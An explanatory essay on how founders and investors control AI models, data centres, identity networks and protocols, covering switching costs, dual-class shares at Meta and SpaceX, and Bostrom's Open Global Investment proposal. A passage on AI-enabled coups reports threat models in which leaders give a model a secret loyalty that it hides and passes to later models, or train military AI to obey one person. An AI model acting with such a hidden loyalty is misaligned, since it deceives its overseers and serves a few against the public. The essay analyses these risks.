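# Founder and Investor Control of AI-Era Infrastructure, and the Commitments Meant to Limit It

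## What does it mean to control infrastructure that others depend on?

Infrastructure is a system that many others build on or need and cannot quickly replace. Roads, ports and power grids are older examples. In the 2020s, people began applying the word to AI models that businesses reach over the internet, the data centres that run them, networks that certify that an online account belongs to a human, and technical standards that let AI programs operate other software. A few founders and early investors hold decisive power over several of these systems. A founder here is someone who started the company or network and still holds shares, office or technical authority in it; an early investor funded the project before many people used it. Some of these founders and investors have promised to limit their power or hand it over. The value of such a promise depends first on what their power consists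 of.

### Dependence

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) treats a system as infrastructure, whatever its size, when others organise their work around it, taking part in some activity requires access to it, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. By that standard, a modest piece of software can qualify, and an enormous data centre is only a technical facility if no outside organisation relies on it.

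Dependence on a system is therefore a matter of how many rely on it, how long a replacement would take and what leaving would cost. The European Union has set numerical thresholds for part of this in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the three EU financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024* (2024) sets out the detailed criteria. For each category of financial firm, such as banks or insurers, supervisors calculate the share of firms that use the supplier for critical or important work, and those firms' share of the category's total assets. Both shares must reach 10% in at least one category, and systemically important institutions must be among the customers. The supplier must also be hard to replace, meaning that for at least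 10% of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has the capacity to provide the same service or moving to one would be "highly difficult". A supplier that meets all these criteria then undergoes a qualitative assessment, which covers how severely an interruption would affect its customers.

The regulation doesn't specify how slow or expensive a move must be to count as highly difficult. Some respondents to the consultation had suggested more than twelve months and at least 5% of a firm's total IT budget. Others thought the 10% thresholds were too low because so many suppliers would meet them. The underlying questions apply reasonably well to an identity network, but the numbers are administrative choices made for finance, and there is no reason to expect 10% to be the right threshold for such a network.

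The three European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025. They used the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by one of the three, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the list had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

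Observers disagree about how hard it is to leave an AI developer. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, usually runs on machines that its developer owns or rents. Customers reach it through an application programming interface (API), an address to which their own software sends requests. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) estimates that replacing one such address with another takes an afternoon. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists obstacles that this estimate omits: conversation history and the personalisation built on it, tools wired into a company's software production, and the associated credentials and access policies. It also cites an estimate that shifting use towards open models, whose files anyone can download, would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. The paper argues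 that users forgo this saving because they are paying for reliability and integration, as well as avoiding the trouble of a move. The figure is therefore a poor measure of that trouble alone, and the paper does not regard the obstacles as insurmountable.

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, define "cognitive infrastructure" partly by dependence: products rely on a service so heavily that switching would require substantial re-engineering or measurably worsen cost, quality or legal compliance. A separate 2026 paper with the same main title adds that a business can depend on one provider even in a market that has several. It also predicts that software that routes requests among many models will make switching easier over time. The two papers are probably about different customers. A firm that sends text and receives text back can change supplier by editing a line of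 code, but a firm that runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, has to reconnect them and test everything again.

A large data centre is hard to leave. Its tenants store large amounts of data there that are slow and expensive to move, and over the years they have built its networking, storage and identity checks into their own systems. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that these ties, along with government security authorisations that took cloud companies years to obtain, help make the position of cloud companies more durable than that of model developers. Customers can also depend on a data centre without knowing it. Competing models may run on the same cloud or on chips from the same supplier, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out, so a customer who switches models may not have changed the provider they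 most depend on.

A proof-of-human identity network such as World is hard to replace because of its enrolled population. The network issues a credential showing that its holder is a distinct living person, which is useful because websites and apps accept it. A rival could write equivalent software, but it would then have to enrol people again one at a time and persuade each website to trust its credential.

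A protocol is a shared set of rules for how programs exchange messages. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets AI agents use outside tools and data through one common format. Anyone can copy the rules, and leaving the protocol doesn't require replacing any machines, but a toolmaker that switches to a different format alone loses its connection to every AI application that kept the old one. A group that switched together would lose much less, so the number of users matters more for a protocol than for a data centre.

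### Ownership and control

Here, ownership means a claim on profits, and control means the power to decide what a system does or to stop others from deciding. People conflate the two in everyday speech because the owners of a simple company also control it.

A company divides its ownership into shares. A share normally entitles its holder to a vote and a portion of any profits the company pays out. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, a small group that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Most shareholders never decide anything about the product, because the chief executive makes those decisions.

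Companies can also issue shares that separate voting rights from financial interest. Alphabet, the parent of Google, has Class C shares that carry a claim on profits but no vote, so their holders own part of the company without any say in electing its board. Anthropic's page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the opposite arrangement, in which trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors but are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company.

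Two other legal forms are common in AI. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term ..." The form changes what directors must weigh but does not determine who elects them. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to the people who run it. Its board governs it for a charitable or public purpose. A nonprofit can, however, own shares in a for-profit company or appoint that company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints the board of OpenAI's for-profit business.

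A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, with rules for agreeing on each new entry so that no single record-keeper has to be trusted. Operators called validators check new transactions and add them to the record, and the network usually pays them in tokens, which are tradable digital units that it issues. Tokens often carry one vote each on how the network runs, so a person with a tenth of the tokens has a tenth of the votes. Like a share, a token has a price and sometimes a vote, but it usually gives no legal claim on any company's profits. Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors of AI work, issues its own token.

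Even a blockchain network without a board or a chief executive runs on software that someone has to be able to change. In some networks, that person is the holder of an upgrade key, a digital credential that allows changes to the software or the rules. Users who dislike a change can sometimes start a fork, a copy of the network that continues under different rules or different people. How much a fork protects them depends on how many others join it.

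### Legal, technical and informal control

Legal control is power that a court or a public authority will back. It usually takes the form of votes and board seats, but a contract can also confer it. A lender or supplier that owns no shares may have the right to refuse consent to a sale or a change of plan. Legal control depends on other people's obedience. Shareholders elect directors and directors pass resolutions, but an engineer has to carry them out.

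Technical control is the ability to directly make the system do something. It belongs to whoever holds the upgrade key, runs the hardware or publishes the official version of the software that everyone else installs. For hosted AI models, this control is extensive. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) explains that the vendor decides which version of a model answers under a given name, how requests pass between models, how many requests a customer may send and when a model shuts down. A vendor can make changes like these without changing its prices. Besanson and Celani describe how a provider could serve its own applications faster than its customers' applications, or withhold new features from customers. They suggest measuring response times for both under the same conditions and flagging gaps above roughly 15% that last a week without a documented reason. A gap can also have an innocent cause,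 since software closer to the model's servers tends to run faster.

An episode in June 2026 showed unusually clearly how legal and technical control can be in separate hands. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The government had the legal power to give the order, only Anthropic had the technical power to carry it out, and customers had neither. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The episode is weaker evidence of dependence. Anthropic had widely released Fable only in the week of the order,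 according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so customers had had little time to build on it. The company's other models also stayed available throughout.

Owning a computer does not always mean controlling what runs on it. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, considers an AI agent that runs on a person's own laptop under permissions that the vendor wrote and can still revise. Conversely, a company that rents all its computers from a cloud provider can decide what its model does until the provider cuts off its access.

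Informal control comes from staff who will follow a particular person, a reputation that makes other developers defer, or money the project cannot do without, rather than from any document. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week, although neither he nor Microsoft had the votes to overrule the board. Informal control is hard to measure before a conflict tests it. It is also hard to give away, because a founder cannot transfer colleagues' loyalty by signing a document.

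### Giving up profits, votes or technical authority

Founders' public pledges often mix different promises, such as to give away a fortune, to stop voting, or to hand a network "to the community", and readers tend to treat these as the same.

Suppose a founder holds 20% of a company's shares. Each of those shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, so the founder has about 71% of the votes. The founder also holds the only upgrade key to a network that the company built. A pledge to donate all dividends to charity changes who receives the money, but the founder keeps the votes and the key. Exchanging the ten-vote shares for ordinary ones cuts the founder's votes to 20% without changing the founder's claim on profits. The founder can still use the key to rewrite the network's rules, though the directors might sue afterward. Passing the key to a committee of five outsiders ends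 that ability, unless the company's board appoints the committee. In that case, a founder who hands over the key before exchanging the ten-vote shares can elect the board, which can then choose a more compliant committee.

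## Why might control by a few founders and investors be dangerous, and would spreading it be safer?

Shareholders who dislike how a founder runs an ordinary company can sell their shares, and customers can usually buy elsewhere. The worry about AI infrastructure is political as well as commercial. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could let a very small group govern, or overthrow a government, without the consent of the many people whom rulers have always needed.

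### How a small group could take and keep power

The argument is that anyone who wants to run a large company or stage a coup needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do that work, a leader would need chips and money instead of people's cooperation. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar said that it is hard to turn money into human labour because people have particular skills, they decline some tasks, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. An AI workforce can grow as fast as its owner can obtain computing capacity. AI systems could also replace the civil servants, judges and journalists who now restrain the powerful. Citizens would lose leverage too, because nobody would need their labour, and a government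 that drew its revenue from AI companies would depend less on taxpayers.

AI may never become good enough at the work needed for a coup. The profile concedes that abilities such as persuasion may have a low ceiling. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but put the date for all human occupations at 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap makes the dates poor evidence for either side. A coup doesn't require full automation, though, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene. A stronger objection is that a leader who isn't sure AI systems will follow orders has good reason not to rely on them for a coup.

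Whoever controls a leading AI model gets this labour first. A developer can use its best model internally before anyone else has access, run as many copies as its computers allow, and change how the model behaves. Forethought's researchers call a seizure of power that relies on such systems an "AI-enabled coup". A head of state might have military AI trained to obey one person instead of the law. A company's leaders might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it serves their interests while appearing to work normally, and it might pass that loyalty on to later models it helps build. An attacker might also hack many military systems at once.

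This step applies much better to models and data centres than to other infrastructure. Controlling World or the Model Context Protocol gives someone power over other people's access, but it does not supply a workforce.

Competition among AI companies weakens the case that control by a few founders and investors is dangerous. If several developers sell models of similar ability, their customers, their rivals and public officials can all use similar AI labour. States can also restrain a company by regulating it, seizing its assets or ordering it to cut off access to a model, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. But competition helps little if the best systems stay inside the company that built them, and a state strong enough to overrule a founder could misuse AI itself. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize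 power.

Existing checks on power may also react too slowly. Hadshar told Qureshi that they evolved "over many centuries to work at human speeds" and may not work at AI speeds. Elections come every few years, and outsiders may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power. Hadshar can imagine elections continuing in the United States while biased AI systems run by large technology companies help choose the candidates.

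Almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, so they would have strong reasons to prevent it. Hadshar accepts that this is the strongest objection to her view. She replies that people may not notice in time, that war or unemployment may distract them, and that very high returns on capital may buy off some of the elite. The June 2026 order gives the objection some support, because it came within a week of a model's wide release and so shows that at least one authority can move quickly. But that authority was the executive branch, whose leaders are among the people who could misuse AI to take power, and the order is weak evidence of how fast courts or legislatures would act.

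Finally, an early advantage may become permanent. If AI can do AI research, a developer can use each model to build a better one and widen its lead over rivals. A ruler with an automated army and economy would have little to fear from strikes or uprisings. AI could keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. The research feedback may turn out to be weak, or rivals may start their own a few months later. Qureshi raised the objection that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both fell. Those precedents offer limited reassurance, because foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime and a single world power would face none. Still, no government has yet tested whether AI can keep it in power for generations. The danger does not depend entirely on control being permanent, because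 a brief lead might be enough to take over a government even if other countries later caught up.

### Why AI favours central decisions

Power could also become more centralised without anyone scheming for it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both this case for local decisions and the related one that no central office could process so much information.

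The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as managers of cafés in a chain. Each party makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. The parties divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a game theory formula that bases each party's share on what it adds to the partnerships it could form. Managers who own their cafés have something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, so they have more reason to make the effort.

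Whether headquarters should own the cafés depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the return on effort. The second, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could earn alone. Measured against that return, central ownership adds (λ − 1)/6 to a manager's incentive and takes away α/2. It also strengthens headquarters' own incentive. Central ownership therefore produces more whenever

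λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could earn half as much alone, central ownership does better whenever joint direction multiplies the return by more than 2.5. It can sometimes do better below that level too.

The calculation assumes that headquarters can make use of any café it owns. If instead a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café and the manager loses a reason to work hard, so local ownership is better. This is Hayek's case. AI undermines it when a model can use sales records, transcripts and sensors to learn what the manager knows.

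Processing capacity enters in the same way. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow ten cafés needs λ to exceed about 12, while one that can follow all 100 needs it to exceed only about 1.2. AI that reads more information at once raises K, which lowers the λ required.

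The evidence so far comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' combined market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases fit the theory, but retail concentration has other possible causes, and a larger market share does not show that local managers have less discretion.

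Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to survive under several conditions:

- The relevant knowledge resists recording, as with a facial expression, a rare medical case or an unusual personal taste.
- A decision has to be made faster than a signal can travel to the centre and back.
- Events arise that no contract foresaw, so that even AI agents need authority to act on their own.
- The law limits mergers, requires companies to let customers move their data, or reserves a decision for a licensed professional.
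- People simply want a human to decide, for example when a judge passes sentence.

They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though not steadily, because local judgement is especially useful in turbulent periods. Knowledge can also move from headquarters to local businesses. If AI lets a café owner copy a chain's expertise, the owner may no longer need the chain. But the owner would depend on whoever runs the AI model instead, so the economy could have more independent cafés and still have more centralised infrastructure.

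The model measures total output, not what headquarters might do with its power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those in charge are accountable.

### The case for keeping control in few hands

Founders often defend their control as a way to protect their company's mission. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) explains why a developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, might avoid the stock market. A listed company must disclose plans that its rivals would like to see, and activist investors can press it to change course. Bostrom imagines executives telling stock analysts that they gave up billions of dollars because they saw a 40% chance that their models were conscious or otherwise deserved moral concern.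 Private investors who already shared the founders' aims would be easier to persuade, and founders with extra votes would not need investors' agreement.

The same votes would protect a founder who had abandoned the mission. The record of dual-class companies, which issue shares with unequal votes, can partly show how founders use them in practice. The 80,000 Hours profile argues more generally that people whose power is secure have little incentive to keep serving others when it becomes inconvenient.

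Spreading control could also give more people access to dangerous abilities. If only one organisation has a model that can help design a biological weapon, that organisation can restrict access to it. A sole developer can also pause to test a new model, whereas one with close rivals may lose its lead by doing so.

The argument about weapons is strong against spreading copies of a model but much weaker against spreading authority over a single copy. Requiring five trustees to agree before a company releases a model creates no new copies, while publishing the model's files creates copies that nobody can recall. The profile suggests a middle course in which developers share their best systems widely when that is safe and otherwise only with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. It also warns that the struggle to become the sole developer could encourage reckless risk-taking.

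Dividing authority also carries a risk, because groups can fail to coordinate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare a hub, which needs one link to each member, with a fully decentralised group, which needs a link from each member to every other. For twenty members, that is 20 links against 380. A hub can also enforce agreements by threatening to cut a member off from the whole network. That power is useful, but it is also a reason to fear whoever controls the hub. In an emergency, a committee might argue while a faulty system kept running. One remedy is to let any member halt the system but require several to restart or change it, although a member could then abuse the power to halt.

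Hadshar favours more than one developer. She told Qureshi that she was sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worried about international bodies that would put all development in one institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a satellite network. In their model, an international body would set the terms and hire several competing developers.

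### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's own proposal, Open Global Investment (OGI), relies on company law instead of a new institution. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them while promising not to nationalise them. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom describes OGI as "basically the status quo", or an ideal that the status quo partly approximates, and says he does not hold the view with great conviction.

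His most detailed example is a single American company called AGI Corp. Every share would carry a claim on profits, but a Class A share would have one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Class A might be open to anyone in the world, and the other two classes only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to founders and other key parties. Investors from any one country might together be limited to, say, 20% of the shares.

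To make seizure harder, the company could place data centres in several countries. It could also give each country in a group its own cryptographic key for sending regular signals to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. If nine countries held keys and at least four signals were required, six countries would have to stay silent to shut the data centres down, so no country could do it alone.

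Bostrom gives three main reasons for the plan. Courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a body designed for AGI would be untested. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to protect the company, and perhaps a little less reason to race against it. Existing AI companies and governments might also accept the plan. He also expects a "dual veto", since either the company or its host government could block a project, while a nationalised project would need only the government's approval.

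He argues that OGI would be more equal than American nationalisation, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. That figure also assumes that American voters would control the project, though even Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of the Manhattan Project until after President Roosevelt died.

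However, the estimate for OGI is based on stock ownership, and votes in AGI Corp could be distributed very differently. If founders held 1% of the shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but the basic model doesn't require this. He also acknowledges that a host government might restrict sales abroad. Foreign shareholders could then own part of a company whose products they cannot use.

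In the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, recalled turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation so as not to add to the risk of human extinction. Dai argued that the paper's plan seems to legitimise extra influence, or extremely high returns, for founders and early investors who had increased that risk. Dai said this would be unfair and would reward the wrong behaviour, and complained that the paper did not discuss the problem.

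Bostrom replied that the economy does not generally tie financial rewards to effects on extinction risk, and that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules. According to the summary in *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, he considers moral praise and blame better tools. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, if total rates stayed well below 100%.

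This is a reasonable answer about money, but it largely leaves open the question of influence. A tax on a founder's gains reduces the founder's wealth and may force the sale of some shares, but a founder with 1,000 votes per share could sell most of them and still outvote everyone else. Another participant in the discussion would accept OGI only if regulators required companies to reinvest most of the new money in safety research. That participant would also require existing owners' stakes to be heavily diluted or redistributed so that a few early holders could not dominate the vote. Another suggestion was a contract in which a major owner would agree to give up some power once the other major owners had signed the same promise.

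## How do founders keep voting control after selling shares to the public?

A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres can raise the money by selling shares on a stock exchange. If every share carried one vote, a founder who sold most of the company this way would lose control. Dual-class shares prevent this by letting the founder keep shares with extra votes, usually ten each.

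### The arithmetic of extra votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of the company's equity, all of it in shares with k votes, and every other share has one vote. The founder then has ks votes for every 1 − s votes that everyone else has, so the founder's share of the total, V, is

V = ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If a founder owns a fraction s of the equity in shares with k votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder has a majority when ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs more than 1/11 of the equity (about 9.1%) for a majority, and one-sixth for two-thirds of the votes.

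By the same formula, a founder can sell much of their stake and still hold a majority of the votes. A founder with 30% of the equity has 81% of the votes, and would still have 64% after selling half of that stake, provided that the sold shares lose their extra votes. With ordinary shares, the same sale would cut the founder's votes from 30% to 15%.

Meta fits the formula almost exactly. In 2025 its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 13.5% of the equity and about 61% of the votes, because he owned nearly all of the ten-vote shares and hardly any of the one-vote shares.

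### SpaceX

SpaceX is a more complicated case and matters more for AI. Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI had already bought the social network X, so one set of shareholder votes now covers all of these businesses. SpaceX began trading on 12 June. It raised about $85.7 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and planned to spend part of the money on AI computing capacity.

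SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public, which carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and Musk holds most of them. The preliminary prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put his share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%, the figure usually quoted. It gave 82.3% if the banks running the sale exercised their option to buy extra shares. They exercised it in full, so the lower figure applies.

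Musk owned about 46% of the shares at the listing, and for that stake the simple formula gives 90% of the votes. It overshoots because about 850 million of his shares were Class A, with one vote each, and because other people held roughly 480 million Class B shares, with ten. The second fact accounts for most of the gap. A formula that allows for both is

V = (a + 10b) / (A + 10B),

where a and b are the founder's Class A and Class B shares, and A and B are the totals for each class. With the prospectus's numbers it gives 82.4%.

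Other published figures count different shares. Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reports the stake given in an August filing, which includes 350 million shares he could acquire by exercising options. A table in the prospectus counts the same options and gives him 84.4% of the votes. Fortune (2026) reported 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes before the listing. Excluding 1.3 billion Class B shares that Musk has not yet earned brings the prospectus's figures very close to Fortune's.

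Musk keeps one billion of those 1.3 billion shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Keeping the rest depends on market values and on data centres beyond Earth. He can vote all of them in the meantime. He would have had about 78% of the votes at the listing without them, so he did not need them for control, but they would help him keep it if he sold other shares.

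Musk's share of the votes has probably risen since. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, so sales by other insiders reduce the total number of votes. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 8.25 billion Class A and 5.33 billion Class B shares in mid-October. If Musk's holding had not changed since the August filing, he had about 86% of the votes in mid-October and about 45% of the equity, slightly less than at the listing.

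### Control of the board

The charter, the company's founding document, also protects Musk in ways that do not depend on his share of the total vote. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All voting shareholders elect the rest together. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Class B holders must also approve certain mergers and sales of the company.

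These rights make the 9.1% threshold almost irrelevant to control of the board. In October, people other than Musk held only about 115 million Class B shares. If they kept those shares, Musk could sell all his stock except slightly more than 115 million Class B shares and still choose most of the directors, with less than 1% of the company's equity. He would, however, lose his majority in votes of all shareholders. He has agreed not to sell any shares for 366 days after the listing.

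SpaceX can also raise more money without reducing Musk's voting power by issuing Class C shares, which carry no votes. Its charter authorises ten billion of them. None were outstanding at the listing, but the company could, for example, use them to pay for an acquisition.

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where state law lets a listed company set conditions for shareholders who want to put a proposal to a vote, and SpaceX has adopted them. Except when nominating directors, a proposer must have held at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of all shares, for six months, and must also seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together held less than 18% of the voting power at the listing, so a proposer has to seek Musk's support.

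Disputes between shareholders and the company go first to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court. Arbitration is mandatory only if a court refuses, in a final judgment, to transfer a case there.

Relying on press reports, CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials objected to several of these terms before SpaceX published its registration statement. According to Fortune, the published statement contained every provision they had criticised. In *SpaceX's investors are giving up control to buy into Musk's vision*, the finance scholar Johan Sulaeman (2026) argued that the share structure shifts the risks of poor governance onto public investors, while xAI's use of fossil fuels to power its data centres shifts environmental costs onto everyone else. Investors could see the terms before choosing to buy shares, but people who live near a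 data centre had no such choice, and customers who come to depend on Grok will have no vote.

### How common dual-class listings are, and how they have performed

Dual-class listings used to be rare among initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. In the United States, they made up 1.4% of IPOs in 1980, 6.6% in 2000, and 33% in 2021, according to finance professor Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). The share reached 41% in 2025, the highest since the data began in 1980. Over the whole period, 961 of 9,343 IPOs were dual-class, or about 10%. The annual share varies widely, and was 21% in 2022. Among technology companies, the 2025 share was 48%, but that was only 15 of 31 companies.

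Ritter also calculated how the shares performed over the three years after the first day of trading. He compared each with the whole stock market and with companies of similar size and valuation.

| IPOs from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from the market, in percentage points | Difference from similar companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
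| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

The dual-class technology companies had much higher returns than the single-class ones. Outside technology, the difference almost disappears when each company's returns are compared with those of similar companies. The sample excludes banks, property trusts, foreign companies listed through depositary receipts and shares offered below $5, among others. Returns for IPOs in 2023 and 2024 are measured only through the end of 2025.

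Extra votes did not necessarily cause the higher returns. Founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control, so their companies might have done well with ordinary shares too. Timing also affects the comparison, because about a fifth of the single-class technology IPOs took place in 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with about an eighth of the dual-class ones. A few enormous successes can also greatly raise an average.

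Returns are a poor test of whether dual-class shares reduce a company's value, because investors who dislike weak votes can pay less for the shares at the start. *What's in a vote?* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to their fundamentals, both at the IPO and for at least five years afterwards, but that their later returns were not abnormally low. These companies also changed chief executives less often, which could mean that good founders had time to finish their work or that bad ones were hard to remove. The main theories of dual-class shares disagree on this point.

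### Long-term vision and entrenched failure

Law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made the best-known case for founder control in 2016. They argue that a founder may see value in a plan that outsiders cannot verify, so investors who honestly believe the plan is failing may dismiss the founder just before it would have succeeded. Control lets the founder continue with the plan, and the other shareholders receive their proportional share of any profit. Goshen and Hamdani call what the founder is protecting "idiosyncratic vision". They accept that control also makes it easier for a founder to take more than a fair share, and they want the law to prevent that without letting other shareholders overrule the business plan.

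In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned that the millions of small shareholders in a large company could not supervise a hired manager who owned no shares. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that a controlling founder solves this problem, because someone with a large stake is watching the managers. They cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet.

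The argument is weaker when the founder is also the chief executive, as Musk and Zuckerberg are, because he is then supervising himself. The examples are also famous successes, and a fair test would include controlled companies that failed.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, also law professors, argued in 2017 that the case for founder control weakens with time. Cremers summarises their reasoning in *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*. The founder's leadership becomes less beneficial as the original vision is realised and the founder has less to add, while the drawbacks of control grow because founders tend to sell shares but keep their votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's leading example was the media company Viacom, where Sumner Redstone still controlled about 80% of the votes in his nineties while a lawsuit contested his mental capacity.

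The cost grows as the gap between a founder's votes and equity widens. Suppose a founder spends $100 million of the company's money on a worthless pet project. A founder with half of the equity bears $50 million of the loss. One with 10% bears only $10 million but, with ten-vote shares, still has 53% of the votes and can approve the project. By this measure, Zuckerberg has a weaker financial reason than Musk to avoid waste. Musk's incentive could also weaken, since SpaceX's rules would let him keep control of the board after selling almost all of his shares.

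The two theories are compatible if they apply to different stages of a company's life, and studies of share prices fit this fairly well. Cremers lists several older studies that found lower valuations for dual-class companies overall, and newer ones that found higher valuations when the companies were young or growing fast. AI developers are mostly young and growing fast, so this evidence favours founder control for now. But these studies measure only what shareholders gain or lose. A founder could make shareholders rich while using an AI model in ways that harm customers or the public, and the share price might not fall.

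### Sunset clauses

If founder control is useful early but harmful later, a company can limit how long it lasts with a sunset clause, which turns shares with extra votes into ordinary ones after a set date or event. The date is often seven to ten years after the listing. The event might be the founder dying, leaving office, or holding less than a set percentage of the equity.

Sunset clauses end a founder's extra voting power under set conditions. A clause that takes effect when the founder's stake falls below a minimum limits the gap between votes and equity. One that takes effect when the founder dies or leaves keeps control from passing to heirs, but it does nothing about a failing founder who stays. A fixed end date covers that case, but it could also take control from a good founder halfway through a long project. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed a fixed date that shareholders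 unconnected to the founder could vote to extend.

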